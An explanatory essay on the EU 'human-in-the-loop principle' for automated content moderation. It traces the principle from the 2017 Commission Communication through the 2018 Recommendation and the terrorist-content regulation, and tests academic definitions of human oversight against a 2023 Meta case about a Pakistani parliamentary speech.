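# The "human-in-the-loop principle" in EU platform regulation: what it means and who defines it

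## The 2017 Commission text that introduced the principle

In European Union platform regulation, the "human-in-the-loop principle" is the idea that a person should take part when software judges whether something posted online is illegal. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, used the phrase in a September 2017 policy paper on illegal content but did not define it. EU legislators have since put related requirements into binding laws, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online intermediaries. They have used different words each time ("human oversight and verification", "human review", "appropriately qualified staff") and have said little about who the person is, what they must know or when they must act.

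The European Commission's 2017 policy paper *Tackling Illegal Content Online* (COM(2017) 555, "the Communication") cites an estimate of around 8,000 tweets and 1,000 Instagram photos posted every second. No company can have a person review each one, so software does the first sorting, and platforms have to choose where human involvement (any part a person plays in an automated decision process) is worth its cost.

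### How a platform moderates content

Content moderation is what a platform does to detect, assess and act on content or accounts that break the law or its own rules. When a user uploads something, software may check it before it appears or shortly afterwards, using two main methods. Hash-matching computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that someone has already judged illegal, so it can find only copies of those files. A classifier is a statistical model trained on labelled examples. It estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category such as hate speech, so it can flag a post that nobody has seen before. The platform sets the scores at which the system acts. For example, it might delete items automatically above a very high score, send those with a middling score to a person, and leave the rest alone.

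People also flag content. The channels the Commission listed in 2017 included court orders, notices from the police, rights holders and ordinary users, and notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with particular expertise in one kind of illegal content. Flagged items that the software does not settle go into a queue for a reviewer, who may be an employee or a contractor. The reviewer compares the item with the law or the platform's rules and leaves it up, restricts it or removes it. After a removal, the platform should tell the uploader, who can file an appeal, which the Commission called a "counter-notice". If the platform accepts the appeal, it restores the content.

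A person can therefore choose what goes into the hash database, set the classifier's thresholds, work through the queue, or hear the appeal. These roles differ a good deal in what the person can see and change, and the phrase "human in the loop" alone could refer to any of them.

The usual reason for involving a person is that a person can consider context. Keller (2017), in *Problems with Filters in the European Commission's Platforms Proposal*, gave the example of war footage from Syria. ISIS may post a clip as propaganda, and a human rights group may post the same clip as evidence. The files are identical, so their hashes are too, and a matching tool cannot tell the two posts apart.

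### Soft law and binding law

EU institutions act on platforms through binding and non-binding texts. According to the European Union's *Types of legislation*, binding acts include regulations, which apply in full across the EU, and directives, which set a goal that each country must reach through its own laws. The Commission normally proposes these acts, and the European Parliament and the Council, which consists of national ministers, adopt them jointly. National authorities and courts apply them to companies, while the Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. The Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over what the acts mean.

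Soft law covers official texts that guide conduct without binding it, such as communications, recommendations and guidelines. The Commission can issue a communication or a recommendation on its own, without a vote in Parliament. In *Belgium v Commission*, the Court described recommendations as a power "to exhort and to persuade" (excerpted in teaching material from ERA, a European law academy, 2024). The most cited definition of soft law, which Láncos (2019) takes from the legal scholar Francis Snyder, still allows for "indirect" legal effects as well as practical ones. For example, national courts must take relevant recommendations into consideration when they decide cases.

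The European Commission described the Communication as guidance that created no binding rules, but said it would decide by May 2018 whether to propose legislation. A platform could therefore ignore the human-in-the-loop principle in 2017 without breaking the law, and the Communication's practical effect came mostly from the prospect of legislation.

The guidance built on a binding act, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under the directive, a company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material as long as it does not know of it, or removes it "expeditiously" once it does. Platforms feared that searching for illegal content would give them this knowledge and lose them the protection. The Commission replied that searching does not in itself forfeit the protection, provided that the platform acts quickly on what it finds. Once a reviewer recognises a post as illegal, the platform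 knows of it and risks liability by leaving it up, a much greater risk than it takes by removing a lawful post.

### What section 3.3.2 contains

The principle appears in section 3.3.2 of the Communication, under the heading "Using technology to detect illegal content". Most of that section encourages automation, and two sentences cover the role of humans. In the first, the European Commission described what it called current best industry practice, in which automatic tools in most cases narrow down the contentious content "for vetting by human experts", who "then may need to assess" whether it is illegal. In the second, it named this the human-in-the-loop principle and called it "in general, an important element of automatic procedures" for determining illegality, especially where error rates are high or where judging the content requires context.

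So the principle began as a description of what companies already did, for which the Commission cited no source. Elsewhere in the Communication, the Commission says what platforms "should" do, and at the end of section 3.3.2 it "strongly encourages" them to invest in automatic detection, but it uses neither wording for the human expert. The digital rights network EDRi read a leaked draft a week before publication and complained in *Does the EU Commission really plan to tackle illegal content online?* (2017) that the Commission called human intervention important "without actually recommending it". The final text did not recommend it either.

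The Commission set a condition about error rates but gave no figure and did not say which rate it meant. Suppose that one tweet in 10,000 is illegal, and that a classifier catches every illegal tweet and wrongly flags one lawful tweet in a thousand. At 8,000 tweets a second, or about 691 million a day, the tool would flag roughly 69,000 illegal tweets and 691,000 lawful ones. Its error rate would be 0.1 per cent as a share of all lawful tweets, but about 91 per cent as a share of the tweets it flags. The assumptions other than the posting rate are invented, but the gap is typical of searches for rare things, and a platform that wanted to do without reviewers could quote the lower rate. Neither rate includes the illegal posts that a tool misses, which never reach the expert because, in the practice the Commission described, the expert sees only what the software has selected.

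The term "human experts" is no clearer. An expert could be a lawyer, a native speaker of the post's language, a specialist in extremist symbols or a contractor with a week's training, and the choice affects the result. Keller and the legal scholar Annemarie Bridy pointed out in a 2016 submission, which Keller reproduced, that platform staff cannot know which uses of a film or song the owner has licensed. They cited a lawsuit in which the media company Viacom listed as infringing some YouTube videos that its own marketing department had uploaded. The Commission's Communication was much more exact about trusted flaggers, suggesting criteria for their training, quality assurance, independence and conflicts of interest, and in some cases audits and certification. It suggested nothing comparable for the person inside the platform who decides what happens to the flagged post.

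The Commission also left open when the human review should happen. The order of the words (tools narrow down, experts vet) suggests that a person reviews content before it is removed. But section 5.2, on preventing re-uploads, mentions temporarily suspending content until someone can appraise it in more depth, which would keep the post offline during the review. For news, this can matter as much as the final decision. Oleg Soldatov, a legal researcher writing for the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, observed that a wrongful removal can do damage even when the platform quickly reverses it, because online communication happens in real time.

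The Commission also did not write that the expert can overrule the software. Its experts "assess", which could mean that they have the final say or that they give an opinion which someone else, or another system, may disregard. The words "may need to" weaken the requirement further. They could mean that the expert looks at every selected item but only sometimes has to consider the law, since a breach of the platform's own rules is enough for removal. They could also mean that some selected items need no human assessment at all. The first reading fits the sentence better, but the second fits the rest of the Communication better. The phrase "in general" also implies exceptions, which the Commission went on to make.

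### Deletion without a reviewer

In section 4.1 the European Commission wrote that fully automated deletion or suspension can be "particularly effective" and "should be applied where the circumstances leave little doubt" that the material is illegal. Its two examples were material that law enforcement authorities have notified and known illegal content that a platform has removed before. The Commission never used "should" when describing the human expert's role.

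Keller quoted the two passages one after the other as evidence that the Commission had too much faith in algorithms. They do not strictly contradict each other, and one can read them together as a rule that sends doubtful content to a person and clear content to a machine. That is a sensible rule of thumb. Nobody benefits when a moderator has to watch the same video of child abuse again and again. The Commission itself noted that such material is easier to identify as illegal than a defamatory statement, which generally requires careful analysis of the context.

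The Commission's two examples of clear cases are a problem because they depend on the source of the accusation or on what happened to an earlier copy, not on the post the platform is reviewing. A platform might remove the Syrian clip from an ISIS account and store its hash, and a human rights group might later upload the same file. Section 4.1 points to automatic deletion because the clip is known content, but section 3.3.2 points to a human expert because the clip's legality depends on context. The Commission did not state which passage prevails.

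The Commission recognised the problem and wrote in section 5.2 that automatic systems for keeping removed content down "should allow for context-related exceptions". Keller replied that such systems cannot do so "by definition". That is probably a little too strong, since a platform could exempt the accounts of known news organisations or send matches from those accounts to a reviewer. But someone would have to draw up the list of accounts, and it would not include witnesses who film events on their phones.

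Police notices raise a different difficulty because the person who has reviewed the content works for the accuser. At Europol, the EU's police agency, that person is a security expert in a unit set up for the purpose. Graham Smith, a technology lawyer, made this the centre of his criticism in SCL's *Should We Be Building Online Prior Restraint Machines?* (2018). He argued that offline, courts make binding decisions about what is illegal, and the police do not, even if they know the subject well. He found no requirement in the Commission's scheme that a court or other competent authority decide. The Commission also accepted that, in a limited number of cases, platforms might remove content reported by a trusted flagger without checking its legality themselves.

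### Safeguards and early criticism

The phrase appears again in section 4.3, this time in quotation marks, where the Commission warned that fast action, such as filtering at upload, can make decisions less accurate and lead to the removal of legal content, "in particular where there is no 'human in the loop'". As a remedy, the Commission said uploaders should generally be able to appeal by sending a counter-notice, even when the removal was automatic. The platform should reply, give reasons if it refuses, and restore the content without undue delay if the counter-notice provides reasonable grounds to think it legal. The Commission did not ask that a person read the counter-notice, so the text did not rule out software both deleting a post and rejecting the appeal. Legislators addressed that gap later, in the DSA.

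The European Commission set out other safeguards alongside the appeal. Platforms should explain their removal policies in their terms of service and publish reports at least once a year on notices, removals and counter-notices. They should also discourage notices sent in bad faith. In doubtful cases they could ask a third party for advice, and the Commission encouraged them to let out-of-court bodies settle disputes. These safeguards can help a user whose post has been removed, but most take effect after the removal and depend on the user complaining. In another post, on the site of her research centre, Stanford CIS (2017), Keller wrote that counter-notices are very important but correct only a fraction of wrongful removals.

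The human-in-the-loop principle drew little attention at first. The European Commission's fact sheet issued with the Communication, *Stepping up the EU's efforts to tackle illegal content online* (2017), mentions complaint mechanisms, transparency and "other safeguards" against over-removal, but not human review. Hohmann's neutral academic summary, *Communication on tackling illegal content online* (2017), covers the Communication section by section but omits the principle.

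The first reactions were about automation as a whole. IP-Watch (2017) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, praised the paper as a step towards a more uniform approach to removals across the EU. Fortune (2017) quoted Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament, who called the push for automated removal "extremely dangerous" and wanted no upload filters in the EU. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected in *EU fails to protect free speech online, again* that the Commission was handing decisions on legality to algorithms that are "notoriously bad at taking context into account".

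The Commission's supporting evidence covered only removal rates and speed. In a sample of notified hate speech, the share that platforms removed had risen from 28 to 59 per cent in six months, though 28 per cent of removals still came only after a week. EDRi objected in *Commission's position on tackling illegal content online is contradictory and dangerous* that the Commission praised takedowns without asking whether the deleted content was illegal. The objection was fair, because the Communication gives no figure for wrongful removals, by machines or by people, although such removals are the basis of the case for a human in the loop.

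The critics disagreed about whether more human review was the answer. *Privatised enforcement and the right to freedom of expression*, a 2018 article on terrorist propaganda and the EU's hate speech code, was the most favourable to it, arguing that companies using automated means should "always" have some form of human intervention so that someone puts posts in context. Keller doubted that this would do enough. Platform employees already handled most notices, she wrote, and companies routinely removed lawful speech to be on the safe side. Smith objected to even a careful employee making these decisions, because a company lacks the legitimacy of a court. If Keller is right, a definition of the principle has to address the reviewer's incentives as well as require a reviewer. No definition that keeps the reviewer inside a company could meet Smith's objection.

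### The 2018 Recommendation

The European Commission published *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2018/334* (2018) five months after the Communication. It was also soft law, but it set out numbered points addressed to member states and to hosting providers, the companies that store users' content. It does not use the phrase "human-in-the-loop". Under point 20, providers that use automated means should have safeguards, in particular "human oversight and verifications", to ensure that their decisions on content are "accurate and well-founded". Providers should use human oversight "where appropriate", and "in any event" whenever they cannot tell if a post is illegal without examining its context in detail.

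The new wording is firmer in some respects. It now uses "should" for human involvement, and it states the safeguard's purpose, against which one could measure a platform's practice. It covers every decision on stored content that involves automated means, whereas the 2017 passage concerned procedures for detecting illegal content. The phrase "in any event" also removes the platform's discretion in cases that depend on context. On a plain reading, a person should now review the human rights group's Syrian clip, whether or not its hash is in a database.

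The Commission also dropped the requirement that the human be an expert, and no longer counted high error rates as a separate reason for involving one. Point 4 defines eleven terms, from "hosting service provider" to "referral", but not human oversight. Oversight ordinarily means continuing supervision of a system, and verification means checking a result, but the Commission did not say how much of either was enough. A company that audited one automated removal in a thousand could plausibly claim to exercise oversight, although the audit would not help the users affected by the other 999.

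The firm part of point 20 also has a practical weakness, because someone or something must first notice that a post needs a detailed assessment of its context. On a large platform, software will usually decide whether to call in a human, and a tool that cannot read context is poorly placed to make that decision.

Recital 27, in the explanatory preamble, includes only the softer half of the rule, which calls for human oversight and verifications "where appropriate". *Recommendation on measures to effectively tackle illegal content online*, a European Commission web page summarising the act, states without any condition that the safeguards "should include human oversight and verification". Depending on which of the three official wordings they read, readers could form different ideas of when a person has to be involved.

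For terrorist content, the Commission asked for more speed and more automation. Under point 35, providers should as a general rule assess a referral from the police or Europol, and remove the content where appropriate, within one hour. Points 36 and 37 call for proactive measures, including automated ones, to find such content and stop users from re-submitting it. The general safeguards, including point 20, still apply. But a small provider with nobody on duty who reads the language of the post will either take longer than an hour or rely on Europol's assessment instead of making its own. Appeals are also a weaker safeguard here. Under point 10, providers need not inform the uploader where content is manifestly illegal and relates to serious crimes that threaten life or safety, and under recital 21 they need not offer a chance to contest the decision either. If a platform wrongly treats a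 post as manifestly illegal, the uploader may never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

Keller's *Comment in response to European Commission's March 2018 Recommendation* criticised this combination because filters will make errors, yet the Commission proposed human review, notice to users and a right to object "only in some cases". EDRi's *European Commission's reckless draft Recommendation on "illegal" content* (2018), written about a leaked draft, called the safeguards "purely optional", since no law obliged companies or governments to adopt any of them. When the final version appeared, EDRi's director, Joe McNamee, accused the Commission of using voluntary measures to avoid legislation that Parliament could scrutinise and courts could review (EUbusiness, 2018).

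The Commission had given itself three months to assess the Recommendation's effect on terrorist content and six months for other content. On 12 September 2018, it proposed a binding regulation on terrorist content. Woods (2018), in *The proposed EU Regulation on online terrorist content*, traces this proposal back to the Communication and the Recommendation.

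## In the loop, on the loop, in command: where the human stands and why

In April 2019, seven months after the Commission proposed its terrorist-content regulation, its High-Level Expert Group on AI defined "human in the loop", a phrase the Commission had left undefined in 2017. The group was writing ethics guidelines for AI in general, not specifically for platforms. It described three positions a person can take towards an automated system, one of which is "in the loop". Researchers have since defined the positions differently, and they disagree about who counts as being in the loop. A moderation case from 2023 is a good test of these definitions because several people handled the post and reached different conclusions.

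### A speech in Pakistan's parliament

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video to Facebook. It showed a Pakistani politician addressing parliament the day before. He spoke of what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) records him saying that conditions would not improve without hanging 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats. He counted himself among those responsible for the country's crisis. Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

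Meta, which owns Facebook, later referred the case to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. According to the Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September 2023, creating reports that sent it for review. Ordinary reviewers, whom Meta calls "at-scale" reviewers, looked at two of those reports. One reviewer found no breach of Meta's rules, while the other found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement. The post stayed up because the outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra level of review. Meta's policy and subject specialists eventually decided that the rules allowed the post. In April 2024 the Board agreed, because a news outlet had shared the speech to inform people and the threat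 was figurative.

Meta was applying its own rules, not the law, and the post came from outside the EU. But the sequence of software, reviewer and specialist is close to the practice the Commission described in 2017, so the case can illustrate how a platform might handle a post of doubtful legality.

### The Expert Group's three positions

The Expert Group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist that accompanies the guidelines, defines the positions as follows:

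- **Human in the loop** means that a person is able to intervene in each "decision cycle" that the system goes through.
- **Human on the loop** is the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation.
- **Human in command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use it, or ensuring that someone can override its decisions.

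The Expert Group mentions the power to override only under "human in command". It says a person in the loop can "intervene", but does not specify whether that means making the final decision.

The European Commission (2019), in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the guidelines, noted that they created no new legal obligations, and reprinted the definitions in a footnote with one difference. The Expert Group had written of the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, but the Commission wrote of "the human intervention" itself. This may be a drafting slip, but it changes the answer in the Pakistani case. If flags reliably put the post in a queue, a person could have stepped in 45 times, which would satisfy the Expert Group's wording. Ordinary reviewers looked at two reports, or about 4 per cent, which would not satisfy the Commission's. Neither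 body defined a "decision cycle". If it meant the whole handling of a post, from the first flag to the final ruling, the case would satisfy the Commission's wording too, because people clearly intervened in that process.

The Expert Group also thought that a human in the loop was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This is plainly right for a large platform if each automated assessment of a post counts as a cycle.

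Each ordinary reviewer dealt with a single report, but a person on the loop, monitoring the tool, could have noticed that one post kept coming back and asked why. The Oversight Board does not mention anyone doing this. Meta had a human in command in the sense that somebody decided to run the software and set up cross-check. Almost every company would pass that test, unless it also requires those in charge to know enough about the system's effects to use their power sensibly.

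The three positions can be combined, and organisations filling in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* may tick as many as apply. Its glossary covers all three, along with human oversight, in a single entry. Under that entry, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### Gates and switches

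Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose dropping the spatial metaphor and asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could then be made, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate", as when a system acts only once a human approves. If the decision would be made anyway but the person could prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch", as when a human has a limited time to veto. The two may look much the same on a reviewer's screen, but when the reviewer is too busy to act, only the switch lets the decision go ahead.

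In the Pakistani case, the same specialists were in the loop for deleting the post and on the loop for keeping it online. Once cross-check applied, Meta would not remove the post until the extra review was complete, so removal required human approval. Keeping it online needed nobody's approval. It stayed up by default for months, and people could only intervene to change that. Baum and Laux expect results like this because their test applies to one decision process at a time. Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes but picks its route unless the driver objects.

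A legislator worried about the removal of lawful speech would want a person to review content before it is deleted. One worried about victims of threats would care more that someone acts on flagged content at all, and review before deletion slows that down.

Baum and Laux also divide the switch by timing. A person may watch in real time and stop an output before it takes effect. A person may audit past decisions and adjust the system, which affects only future decisions. Or a person may set limits in advance and revise them with experience, as when a platform rules that its software may never automatically delete posts from news outlets. Control counts as real-time if the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes, so even a weekly check qualifies if the platform holds its deletions until then.

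### Oversight, review, intervention, verification and supervision

EU laws mostly name tasks instead of positions such as "in the loop". The table below uses the ordinary meaning of the words and, for intervention, the right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Individual laws may use the words differently.

| Task | When the person acts | What the person examines | Power to change the outcome |
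|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | While the system runs | The system, and sometimes single results | Can correct or stop the system; may be unable to change a decision already made |
| Verification | After the software produces a result, preferably before it takes effect | One result, or a sample | Can confirm or reject the result; the procedure determines what a rejection leads to |
| Review | After a decision | That decision | Can uphold or reverse it, given the authority |
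| Intervention | When someone affected by an automated decision asks | That person's case | Can reconsider the outcome after hearing the person |
| Supervision | Before, during or after a decision | The work of staff or software | Can give instructions, perhaps without seeing the case |

In these senses, the two ordinary reviewers in the Pakistani case verified flags, and Meta's specialists reviewed the finding of a breach. Nobody intervened at the outlet's request, because the outlet had no loss to complain about. The record does not show who supervised the reviewers or oversaw the software.

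Official usage is less consistent. The European Commission described human intervention as something an individual can obtain in cases of automated decision-making, which places it after the decision. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses the term in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) for involvement before a decision that keeps it from being fully automated. A platform that provided only the later kind could truthfully say it offered human intervention while still using software to decide every case.

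None of these tasks guarantees that the person does any good, so some writers add a standard of quality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Baum and Laux likewise hold that the human oversight a statute demands requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene. They also caution that counting interventions alone would make some good overseers look idle. Someone who watches carefully and rightly changes nothing leaves no trace in the results, but would have stopped a bad decision had there been one.

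### When the human only confirms

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) gave the name "quasi-automation" to the use of people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated process. His three cases are content moderation, self-driving cars and border searches based on passenger data. Too little time to act or decide is often a sign of quasi-automation. Studies that Wagner cites found that drivers need around 10 seconds to take back basic control from an autopilot and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in an emergency. An EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Speaking about automated decisions more generally, a witness who uses Wagner's term told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a person may look for "three to five seconds" (openparliament.ca).

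Wagner argues that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply once a person has formally taken part. A company can therefore escape the rules by adding someone who has no effect on the decision, and that person may also take the blame. A research team at Umeå University in Sweden, which includes the law scholars Therese Enarsson, Lena Enqvist and Markus Naarttijärvi, studies such semi-automated decisions. The university's *HYDE* project covers policing, welfare and online moderation, and aims to clarify what the human users of these systems are responsible for. In the university's *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making*, Naarttijärvi says that many legal uncertainties and risks remain even when the systems operate with some human control.

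Quasi-automation can occur even where a person must approve each decision. Baum and Laux count that person as in the loop, however routine the approval has become, because no decision can be issued without it. This test covers only the person's place in the process, so they ask separately whether the person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. A moderator who reads Urdu can check a flag on the Pakistani speech independently, but one working from a machine translation would partly depend on software to know what the politician said, and might miss the same metaphor that the classifier missed.

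The Pakistani case as a whole was not quasi-automation, since one reviewer and then the specialists rejected the software's suspicion. It is harder to judge the reviewer who found a breach, because the recorded answer would be the same whether that person weighed the speech carefully and got it wrong or confirmed the flag without thinking. The share of flags that a platform's reviewers confirm overall would be better evidence, provided one also knows how accurate the tool is. In the invented example from the first section, about 91 per cent of the flagged tweets were lawful, so a reviewer who confirmed most flags would almost certainly not be assessing them properly. With a very accurate tool, the same rate could reflect careful work.

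### Three set-ups in formal terms

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model human involvement using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a procedure can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, asks an outside source (the oracle, here a person) a question, and continues with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results. The power to stop the machine with no result does not count.

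They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real questions. Here x is the input, g(x) is the software's output, and f is the human's judgement.

In *trivial monitoring*, the person has no real questions to answer and can only halt the process. Otherwise the result is g(x), whatever the person thinks. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. Chiodo and colleagues consider this set-up especially vulnerable to human failings, because people may defer to the machine, get tired, or lack the courage or perceived authority to stop it. It can also hide faults in the workflow, such as giving the person too little power.

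In *endpoint action*, the person answers exactly one real question, and that answer is the result, f(g(x)). For example, a route planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. The person has real power but depends on what the software provides, g(x). If g(x) leaves out the caption, the uploader's identity or most of a ten-minute speech, even a careful reviewer may answer wrongly.

In *involved interaction* there is more than one real question, with no preset limit, and the software can use each answer in what it does next. The driver and the planner together settle the destination, the timing and the stops. The process is easier to explain because people can see what the machine is doing at many points. But it also becomes harder to say who was responsible for the result, which the paper calls unavoidable.

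Outsiders also can't easily tell which set-up a company runs, because a system might prompt a person for many answers and then ignore or even invert them. Set-ups that are equivalent on paper can also be very different for people. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions conveys as much information as choosing one route from a list of 2²⁰, but nobody can read a list of more than a million routes.

This account conflicts with that of Baum and Laux. A moderator might have to approve every deletion the software proposes, with no option except to approve or block it. For Baum and Laux this is a gate, so the moderator is in the loop. For Chiodo and colleagues it looks like trivial monitoring, a limited form of being on the loop, because the moderator can stop the software but not steer it. The classification depends largely on whether leaving the post up counts as a result or as the absence of one.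 In content moderation it seems better to count it as a result, since the uploader and the readers care about it as much as about deletion. On that view the moderator performs an endpoint action, and the conflict mostly disappears.

Each ordinary reviewer of the Pakistani speech was in effect performing an endpoint action, but neither answer was final. The whole process put the question to several people in turn, so it was closer to involved interaction in the number of times a person was asked. It had little of the benefit of involved interaction, though, as nothing on record suggests that the software learned anything from the reviewer who cleared the post.

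The paper also sorts failures by whether they arise in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The mistaken finding of a breach could fit several of these categories, because the reviewer may have had too little time, seen too little of the speech, or misread it. More training would help only in the last case, and requiring a human in the loop would help in none, because a human was already reviewing the speech.

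### What the human is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) loosely defines a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". Both reviewers and the specialists qualify easily. The three American law professors call this definition problematic but use it because it matches how most regulators think. Their main complaint is that lawmakers add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". To avoid it, they argue, regulators should first decide what purpose the person serves, and the article suggests nine.

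*Correction* is the obvious one in moderation, but different kinds of correction need people in different positions. Correcting an error in one case, or adapting a general rule to an unusual situation such as the Nile metaphor, takes someone who sees the post and can change the result, ideally before removal. Correcting bias takes a person on the loop, who looks across many cases. If a classifier flagged Urdu political speech more readily than English, a reviewer who saw only one post could not know it.

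*Resilience* means having someone who can take over or shut the system down when it fails. This also requires a person on the loop or in command, with a working stop button and no queue of cases to review. *Friction* means slowing the process down, and only a gate does that reliably. In the Pakistani case, cross-check caused the delay, which favoured speech because the post stayed up in the meantime. Had Meta hidden the post until the specialists were ready, the same delay would have worked against the news outlet.

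Some purposes of human involvement concern the people affected more than accuracy. *Justification* requires a person to give reasons that make a decision legitimate, which can happen afterwards, as when Meta's specialists explained why the speech was political rhetoric. *Dignity* requires that someone affected by a decision is not left to a machine alone. Human intervention on request may achieve this better than a prior check the person never sees, even if the result stays the same. An *interface* role involves helping users deal with the system, as a support agent does when explaining a removal, and may require no power over the outcome.

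*Accountability* means having someone to hold responsible. The people who set the thresholds, the staffing and the time allowed have far more control over the error rate than the reviewer, who is easy to blame because their name is on the decision. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects a faulty system. If accountability is the aim, the law should hold the human in command responsible.

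The remaining purposes require little judgement from the person. In a *stand-in* role, the person's presence signals that somebody has attended to human values. In a *"warm body"* role, it preserves a job. Someone who rubber-stamps every decision can fill either role, so a platform that employs reviewers for these reasons may get what it wanted even from quasi-automation, but a legislator who wants reviewers to correct the system's decisions would not.

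### Where the 2017 principle fits

In 2017 the Commission wanted human review to correct individual cases, since it called for a person above all where tools are error-prone or posts must be judged in context. The procedure it described comes closest to endpoint action, in which software selects posts and a person decides what to do with them. If the expert must decide before anything is removed, the review is also a gate to removal. The words "may need to assess" leave this uncertain, and the Commission approved automatic deletion in clear cases, where no person has to review the post first.

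The principle fits the Expert Group's later definition less well, despite sharing its name. The Commission did not expect a person to be able to intervene in every decision cycle. The experts it described have no part when the software does not flag a post or deletes a known file. The Commission also did not describe them as monitoring or adjusting the tools, so they are not on the loop either. The 2018 Recommendation moved some way in that direction with its "human oversight and verifications".

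Under the 2017 description, the Pakistani post had a human in the loop, but from what point depends on who counts as an expert. If ordinary reviewers count, the first person to open a report satisfied the principle, and the outcome could have depended on which of the two reviewers that was. If only people who know Pakistani politics and its rhetoric count, the principle wasn't satisfied until the post reached Meta's specialists. It reached them after an extra level of review, which the outlet received because its account was in cross-check. An ordinary user who posted the same video might not have had that protection.

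## Human verification and human review in the terrorist-content and copyright laws

The Pakistani outlet received its specialist review through a programme that Meta ran voluntarily, but EU law requires some human involvement for two kinds of content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which has applied to terrorist content since June 2022, requires "human oversight and verification" when certain platforms use technical tools against such content. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the Copyright Directive, makes decisions to block or remove uploads "subject to human review". The regulation mentions human involvement in the use of technical tools but not in the complaints procedure, while the directive does roughly the reverse.

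### Oversight and verification under Article 5(3)

The terrorist-content regulation takes its wording almost unchanged from the 2018 Recommendation, but applies it to far fewer companies. A hosting provider must take "specific measures" to protect its service only after a national authority decides that the provider is "exposed to terrorist content", for example because it has received two or more final removal orders in the past 12 months. The provider chooses the measures, which can include more staff, better reporting buttons for users or automated detection. Article 5(8) rules out any obligation to use automated tools. If the provider uses technical measures, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and to avoid removing material that is not terrorist content.

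This rule does not apply to a platform that no authority has designated, even if its filters constantly delete terrorist videos. The best evidence on how the regulation works is *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The agency interviewed 62 experts from authorities, companies, academia and civil society, but does not present them as representative. It found that platforms detect the vast majority of terrorist content with their own tools and remove it under their own terms of service, and that authorities had so far made little use of Article 5. The duty to verify therefore covers only a small part of the automated removal of terrorist content.

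Article 2 defines nine terms, but human oversight is not one of them. Article 5 does not specify whether a person must check every match or only a sample. Its stated purpose, to "avoid the removal", can be read as meaning that a person should check doubtful posts before they come down, since a later check can only restore them. There is also a case for a looser reading, because Recital 23 provides for human oversight only "where appropriate", and a person who supervises the tool and adjusts its thresholds can prevent wrongful removals without seeing any particular post in advance. Perhaps the most natural way to give "oversight" and "verification" separate meanings is to have people oversee the tool and verify the individual results it cannot settle, but the legislators did not say so.

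They did create a way to test compliance, which the 2017 and 2018 texts lacked. An exposed provider must report on its measures within three months and then every year. Under recital 24, these reports should let the authority determine whether a provider that uses automated means has "the necessary capacity for human oversight and verification". An authority could reasonably ask how many reviewers there are, which languages they read and what hours they work. If the measures fall short, it can require the provider to improve them. Some officials FRA interviewed intended to look closely at the effect on fundamental rights. Others said their national law did not give them this task, or doubted they had the training for it.

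The penalties also favour speed. Member states must penalise breaches of Article 5(3), but the European Union set a specific maximum fine, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, only for systematic or persistent failure to meet the deadline for removal orders. A company can therefore estimate the possible fine for slow removal much more easily than the possible fine for careless verification.

### The one-hour deadline

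Under Article 3, a national authority can order a provider to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. The verification requirement in Article 5(3) applies to a different decision, made when the platform's own tool finds content. With a removal order, the authority has already assessed the content, and according to FRA the regulation does not provide for the provider to review it during the hour. A provider can pause the deadline if the order contains manifest errors or too little information to act on, or if the provider cannot comply for technical reasons. FRA does not read any of these exceptions as covering a disagreement about whether the content is terrorist.

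The person who can verify content before removal therefore works for the authority, which may be a police force, an intelligence service, a prosecutor or a media regulator, depending on the country. FRA found courts involved in only a few member states. In Slovenia, a single district court issues all the orders, which would partly answer Smith's objection that the police should not decide what is illegal. The authority must give detailed reasons, which would be hard to write without looking at the content, but the regulation sets no standard for what the official must know. Some authorities have a superior check each draft order, or send unclear cases to an internal board. Many of the officials also admitted that they find certain languages and dialects difficult, especially Arabic, and that translation tools are of limited help.

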